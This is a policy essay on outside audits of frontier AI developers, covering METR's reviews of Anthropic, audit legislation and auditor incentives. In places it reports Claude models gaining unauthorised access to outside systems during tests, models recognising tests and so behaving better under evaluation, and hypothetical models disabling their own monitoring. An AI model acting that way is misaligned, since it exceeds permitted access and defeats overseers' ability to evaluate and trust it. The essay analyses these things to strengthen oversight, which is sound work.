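Some harm occurs before a model becomes a product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An outside partner had built the tests, so an auditor of Anthropic would also have to examine the work of the company's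 outside evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and whether staff follow the rules. But an auditor with a fixed budget who looks at everything will look less closely at each part. A sensible compromise would be to demand a full list of systems, including internal ones, and then concentrate on those that could do the most damage.

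### Keeping an audit up to date

Because different parts of a company change at different speeds, Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and automatically monitoring the behaviour of live systems.

They also want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse if any of them changes. Suppose an auditor concludes that an agent is safe to use with a certain filter and no web browser. If the developer then adds a browser, it has to tell the auditor, and the conclusion is suspended until she has examined the new version.

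Nobody has agreed on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a new review. If every adjustment did, an audit's conclusions would be out of date within a few days. Auditors who reviewed only new models would miss a change of filter, which could matter more than a new model.

### METR's early reviews

METR has done much of the published work on outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR said the companies had not made it leave out anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

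In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

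METR also examines models before release, with less time and access. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but too few of the tasks were hard enough. METR still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

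In its review of Claude Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The review reaches AAL-1 at best.

### The October review

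Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. One section assessed misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It argued that its models probably could not do much harm in secret, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment.

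In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

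The reason for the verdict matters as much as the verdict because safeguards can keep working as models improve, while limited capability protects only temporarily. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily assume that the next model would also be safe.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after the company commented and says none affected its conclusions. However, the public version of Anthropic's own report left out some examples that the reviewers had seen. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and readers cannot judge whether they were right.

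### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic had offered METR better terms before the October review appeared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

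*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's first report under closer access, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, so readers know that they can't check the reasoning.

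On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The filing suggests that METR had raised the right question, though it does not settle whether METR was right about the July models.

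Even preparing for an outside review can turn up problems. Anthropic found three of its four cybersecurity incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some tests with internet access, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Software picked out 9.2 million of those transcripts for a closer look. Six evaluators each reading 100 a day would need about 60 years to get through them. Anthropic used Claude to read them instead. An auditor would also have to use AI. But a model searching for its own misconduct may overlook or excuse it, so the auditor should use a different company's model as well and read a random sample herself.

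In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR's arrangement with Anthropic is close to useless as a check because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

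METR's published criticisms are evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to be honest. The objection that METR lacks authority still stands, because it can tell the public that Anthropic's evidence is inadequate but can't make the company collect better evidence or delay a release.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

In 2026, outside testers also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring. Such testing depends heavily on employees explaining how things are done in practice, and a dispute at OpenAI that October raised the question of how freely they can speak.

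The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He considered talking to METR part of the job. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

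The evidence that would settle this is confidential, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something important. Either way, employees elsewhere will have noticed the outcome, and some may now say less to evaluators. Before an audit starts, a company could reduce the problem by agreeing with the auditor in writing what staff may disclose and through which channel. Brundage and colleagues also call for protected channels for whistleblowers, at least for audits at the highest levels.

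### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois has gone further than California and New York in regulating large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Developers release new models every few months, so the value of an annual audit will depend largely on whether auditors examine how a company decides to release a model or only the models it has at the time of the audit.

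SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary federal pledge released on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

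An auditor hired at the end of December may therefore spend a month with no company standard to audit against. The company will write that standard itself, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing the audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms like itself, but she is right about the gaps. A developer could keep the pledge by giving a team of specialists access to its internal systems for a year, or by paying a firm that helped design its controls to test its public chatbot for two weeks. The accord could at least have required each company to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work and the access it granted, so that outsiders could tell such audits apart.

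### Whether the methods can support a verdict

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside auditors could be valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also seldom make claims about risk precise enough to prove or disprove. They publish scores on tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only better at those tests.

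Models that recognise tests, as GPT-5.2 did, make this worse. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Suppose auditors give a model 1,000 chances to disable its own monitoring, and it never does. By the formula used for AIUC-1, the true rate at which it disables monitoring is probably below 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well because of that, only 100 show what it does when it thinks the situation is real, and the bound rises to 3%. If it recognised them all, the auditors have learned almost nothing about its behaviour in real use.

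Auditors with access inside the company can better check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They can study logs of its ordinary work, and compare its behaviour in tests it seems to have recognised with its behaviour in other tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and logs of ordinary work contain few situations in which the model could have caused a catastrophe.

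The usual reply to doubts like Cotra's is that partial evidence from an outsider is better than a company's word. How much better depends on how often the outsider would catch a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer's monitoring has a serious gap, and the developer would call the monitoring sound either way, so its word provides no evidence. If reviewers would find a gap half the time and never report one that isn't there, a clean review lowers the chance to 11%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance is still about 18%, and the public may be worse off than before if the clean review makes people less vigilant.

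A reviewer who finds a fault has learned something definite, even if her methods are weak. METR could not be sure that Anthropic's risk was low, but it could show that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and that its arguments did not support its conclusions. At present, outside reviews are more useful for exposing weak safety arguments than for confirming that a company is safe. Companies that quote favourable verdicts should also quote the reservations.

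Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that more researchers can examine it and develop standards. Anthropic replies that some of it could help criminals or competitors. The danger from criminals is a good reason to withhold a method for attacking a power grid, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often a monitor missed something. The concern about competitors is harder to dismiss, because information that speeds up other developers could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and would publish a shorter version.

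Auditors could also measure how well they find problems. A developer could train several copies of a model, give some of them a hidden fault, such as a tendency to disable monitoring software, and ask the auditors to identify the faulty copies. If they found eight of ten, readers would have some idea of how far to trust a report that finds no faults. The detection rate for unintended faults would probably be lower, because planted faults are likely to be easier to find.

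## Deciding who may act as an assurer

Under New York's hiring law and the White House accord, companies must judge for themselves whether an auditor is competent. AIUC approves its own auditors. Britain and the United States are considering more formal arrangements. The British government wants to build a profession of qualified individuals, and a bill in Congress would license organisations to assess the largest AI developers.

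### Britain's three options

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its plan in the September 2025 roadmap. The department counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. A narrower count of assurance firms gives 161. The department thought the market could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to wider AI adoption came down. That would require about 30% growth a year for 11 years, so the projection is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

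The roadmap names four barriers that hold back third-party assurers:

- **Quality.** Buyers can't easily tell good services from bad ones. Certificates for assurance skills exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of them. The department also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.
- **Skills.** Assurers need people who understand machine learning, law and standards, and mostly train them in-house because outside courses are expensive or impractical.
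- **Access to information.** Clients worry about trade secrets, and some have never recorded what an assurer needs to see.
- **Innovation.** Assurers see too little of how developers build new systems to design tests for them, and investors have little incentive to pay for the research.

To improve quality, the department considered certifying individual assurers, certifying their processes (such as bias audits), and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals.

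Its main objection to the other two options was that the standards aren't ready. Certifying a process before experts agree on how to do it could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make assurers reluctant to switch when they find a better method. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. Accrediting assurance firms is difficult too, because they offer very different services and there are few standards to accredit them against.

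A profession can start before technical standards are settled, because an auditor needs to know how to sample evidence and when to refuse a job whichever standard prevails. The department's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which assesses people in several specialisms against a common standard of competence. The department expects AI auditing to professionalise first because it is the most mature part of the market. But it thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, so it began with the preparatory work.

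This is a reasonable order, but certifying people mainly addresses the skills barrier and part of the quality barrier. A well-qualified auditor may still work for a firm that depends on one client. The threat of losing a qualification is also weak if anyone can do the work without it. Unlike a doctor who is struck off, an AI auditor expelled from a voluntary scheme could keep taking on clients.

### The consortium and the £11 million fund

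The government's AI Assurance Consortium launched in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills for different assurance jobs, and a map of the information that assurers need from clients. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium. The National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead the work on measurement and innovation.

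Some members have an interest in the result. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and might end up running one. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the industry advisory group, which represents buyers of AI as well as the firms that build assurance tools. These companies know what an audit involves, but some will be audited themselves, and they will have a say in how much information an auditor should expect. The consortium could guard against this by asking assurers separately which information clients have refused them, then publishing the list.

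techUK says demand for assurance is "real and growing", citing investors, insurers and purchasing departments that ask for evidence. Three months earlier, the specialists at the Glasgow workshop had named low demand among the field's biggest gaps. Both may be right if large buyers in regulated industries want assurance and most others do not.

The roadmap also included plans for an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, aimed at the risks of highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026. The fund could pay for a good deal of research, but by Brundage and colleagues' estimates it would cover at most 11 moderate-assurance audits of frontier developers.

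### Two California bills

California legislators proposed two approaches in 2025. One, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol in a state register and would give the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Such a register is cheap and would have helped employers in New York. But enrolment shows only that an auditor has signed up, and a buyer could mistake it for official approval.

The original version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

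A newer proposal resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic. California lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (December 2026).

### Licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House of Representatives bill. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and creates two kinds of outside check. The financial thresholds below apply to a three-year period.

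| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party, with no licence required | An independent verification organisation (IVO) with a federal licence |
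| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

The largest developers would need both. The distinction matters because a company can follow a weak safety framework perfectly.

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the IVO's tests and metrics, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

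The developer would choose and pay its IVO, but it could not suppress a bad report, because the IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommendations, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether that response was enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

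METR's reviews of Anthropic had none of this legal backing. An IVO would also have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and a developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

### What the assessor has to judge

The bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

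Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion of benefits and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is one in 1,000, the expected cost is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 200, the expected cost is $50 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably distinguish these two probabilities, so competent assessors could disagree. They would also have to estimate the benefits, which safety testers aren't usually trained to do.

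ARI, an advocacy group that favours federal rules for AI, objects that the bill lets developers decide initially whether to release a risky model, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. It credits the bill with letting the government halt a release. But that power applies only to imminent catastrophic risks, so a developer could release a model that its IVO considered inadequate if the danger were less immediate.

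### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, seriously departed from its plan, or used methods that technology had made obsolete. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

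That last rule gives assessors a reason to look hard for faults. It may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which would make it harder for officials to spot the serious ones. The threat of losing a licence is less convincing if there are only two or three IVOs, because an official might hesitate to revoke one if that could leave a developer with nobody to hire. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence.

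Much depends on the Under Secretary's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line among the definitions, then gives it a long list of duties with a 180-day deadline. An office that has to recruit experts, write the licensing rules and judge the first applications within a few months may not examine the plans closely.

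If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence that December, existing developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO. So even if all went well, the first regular report might not arrive until mid-2029.

### Where the bill stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and that it was still pending in early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee to consider amendments that month. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he wanted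 to add rules on containing models.

Supporters include Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to Capitol Releases. He also said it had flaws he would like to see fixed.

States would lose more under the bill. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, it would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. ARI objects that this restriction has no end date. Companies would benefit from one set of rules, and the federal assessments would in some ways be stricter than the annual audits Illinois requires. But if the federal office proved ineffective, states could not respond by requiring their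 own audits.

### The industry's own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report in The Information. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, without having verified it. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

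Their model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that can overrule it and must approve most of its rules. An authority without a government supervisor would lack FINRA's main safeguard, and three companies that expect to be audited would help decide who is qualified to audit them.

The case for the plan is speed, since the companies know which tests are worth running and could agree on a format for incident reports within months, while the FRONTIER Act may never pass. They could make the authority more credible by giving people from outside the industry a majority on the board, publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting auditors, and stating what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Stan notes that the authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified.

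### When the client chooses and pays

A developer that chooses its assessor can get a lenient result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five honest assessors each have an independent 30% chance of missing a certain fault. If an official assigned one at random, the fault would go unnoticed 30% of the time. If the developer could quietly commission two reviews and publish only the more favorable one, the chance of a clean report would rise to 51%, and with all five assessors it would be 83%.

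The FRONTIER Act's rule that reports go straight to the government would largely prevent this. But a developer could still read assessors' earlier reports and hire the assessor least likely to notice its particular weaknesses.

A second problem is that an assessor paid by the developer can profit from hiding faults. Suppose an assessor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years if it doesn't report a fault. Reporting the fault would end the contract, losing the assessor $4 million. If someone discovered that it had stayed silent, it would lose its licence, which is worth $20 million in future profits. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is only $2 million, so staying silent is more profitable. Reporting the fault becomes more profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 20%.

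Few companies have revenue above $5 billion and spend $10 billion on AI development, so an IVO would have only a handful of potential clients. Unlike an accounting firm with hundreds of clients, an assessor with three can't afford to lose one.

The bill's conflict rules deal with only part of this, because they don't remove an assessor's wish to be hired again. A compliance auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on its findings. For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to regulations, which must at least require them to disclose their funding.

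### Remedies and what they cost

**Assignment.** If an official or an independent body picks the assessor, assessors can no longer win contracts by being lenient. In the example, the $4 million at stake falls to zero, provided that the developer has no influence over the next assignment. Whoever chooses must know what each assessor is competent to assess, and may come under pressure from developers or from assessors who want work. Choosing at random avoids favouritism but could send a cyber-attack specialist to examine biological risks. A practical compromise is to choose at random among assessors qualified for the job.

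Developers can pool their fees in a common fund that pays the assessors. Assessors are then no longer paid directly by the developers they assess, but someone has to set the price of each assessment. If the fee is fixed, an assessor can increase its profit by doing less work, so the fund needs a way to check quality. The US House of Representatives bill already requires large developers to pay fees that fund a federal register, and Congress could fund assessments the same way.

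There is good evidence that assignment and pooled fees can work together. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

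The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model is hiding something. The result still makes it hard to argue that professional pride alone will keep assessors honest.

**Rotation.** Assessors who must leave after a fixed term have fewer future fees to protect. With one year of the contract left in the earlier example, overlooking the fault would save only $1 million, less than the expected penalty of $2 million. A successor may also discover what the first assessor missed. But an assessor that needs six months to understand a developer's systems would spend a quarter of a two-year term learning, compared with a tenth of a five-year term. Each change also gives another organisation access to the developer's secrets. As a compromise, American accounting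 rules require the partner leading an audit to change every five years but allow the firm to stay.

**Liability.** The law could let victims of a disaster sue an assessor whose careless work contributed to it. This would discourage leniency, but an assessor worth $20 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage. Assessors might also refuse to examine the riskiest models or be unable to get insurance. For this reason, the FRONTIER Act makes licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Capping damages at several times the assessor's fee would keep some of the deterrent without threatening to bankrupt an assessor for a single mistake.

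**Public inspection.** After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded mainly by fees on those companies. A similar board for AI could repeat a sample of each assessor's work. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 30% would mean that an assessor could expect to lose by staying silent, even if the developer still chose and paid the assessor. It would be hard to find inspectors who know as much as the assessors and will accept government salaries.

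The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of such a system, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. This would be most useful if a different IVO carried it out and the Under Secretary chose some cases at random instead of waiting for an incident. Inspection and assignment together look most worthwhile because they address both the choice of assessor and the quality of the work. Rotation makes more sense once there are enough assessors.

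### Private assessors or government testers

The best argument for a market of private assessors is that nobody yet knows the right way to assess frontier AI. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge, and says outside assessors can have more varied expertise than a company's own staff. If several organisations try different methods, one may find what the others miss. Private assessors can also offer higher pay than governments and change their tests without waiting for new regulations. Governments could not test every hospital summariser and bank chatbot themselves.

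The weakness in this argument is that competition pushes assessors to provide whatever the customer wants. A bank buying a test of its own chatbot wants to know about the faults because the bank will suffer from them. A developer that needs an assessment to satisfy a regulator may want the fastest and most lenient one. The market can therefore work well for voluntary tests and badly for compulsory ones, unless someone other than the developer chooses the assessor or checks the assessor's work.

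A government laboratory doesn't need the developer's fees. It can use classified knowledge that it could never share with dozens of private firms, such as which details would help someone build a nuclear weapon. It can also pass its findings directly to officials with the power to act. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, although the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology notes that the institute's remit is limited to security risks.

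Government testers have conflicts of interest too. A government may want its country's companies to win a technological race, or may be a large customer of the company it tests. Ministers can cut a laboratory's budget after an unwelcome finding, and a system that relies on the laboratory's single test will miss whatever that test misses. For the few models that could help to cause mass deaths, government testers' access to secret knowledge probably outweighs these drawbacks. For most other systems, private testing where the system is used is more practical, and governments can do more good by inspecting the testers.

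### Legal protection for certified companies

Supporters of SB 813's original approach could argue that developers have little reason to join a voluntary scheme if they must pay for an assessment and disclose weaknesses but can still be sued as easily as before. They could add that a certificate would give judges and juries an expert standard of reasonable care.

But protection from lawsuits can make developers less careful. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would prevent a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected saving is $100 million, so a developer that has to pay for the damage should buy the safeguard. If a certificate would defeat 80% of the claims, the safeguard saves the developer only $20 million, which is less than it costs. The public would bear most of the risk, and the injured would go largely uncompensated.

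The protection would also make a certificate very valuable and so increase the pressure on assessors to grant it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If a clean bias audit had also protected those employers from discrimination claims, rejected applicants would have been worse off than with no audit law.

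A legislature that still wanted to offer a reward could withhold it from developers that hid information from the assessor or changed the model after certification. It could also let victims overcome the defence by showing that the developer had ignored a known danger. If assessment is compulsory, as it would be for the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act, there is no need for a reward.

Immunity for assessors is easier to defend than immunity for developers, because the developer controls the model and earns most of the profit from it. But the FRONTIER Act gives assessors more protection than this argument justifies. Victims could sue an IVO only over death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyber-attack could not sue an assessor that had knowingly lied about the model involved. Congress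 could remove the protection for deliberate lies without discouraging honest assessors.
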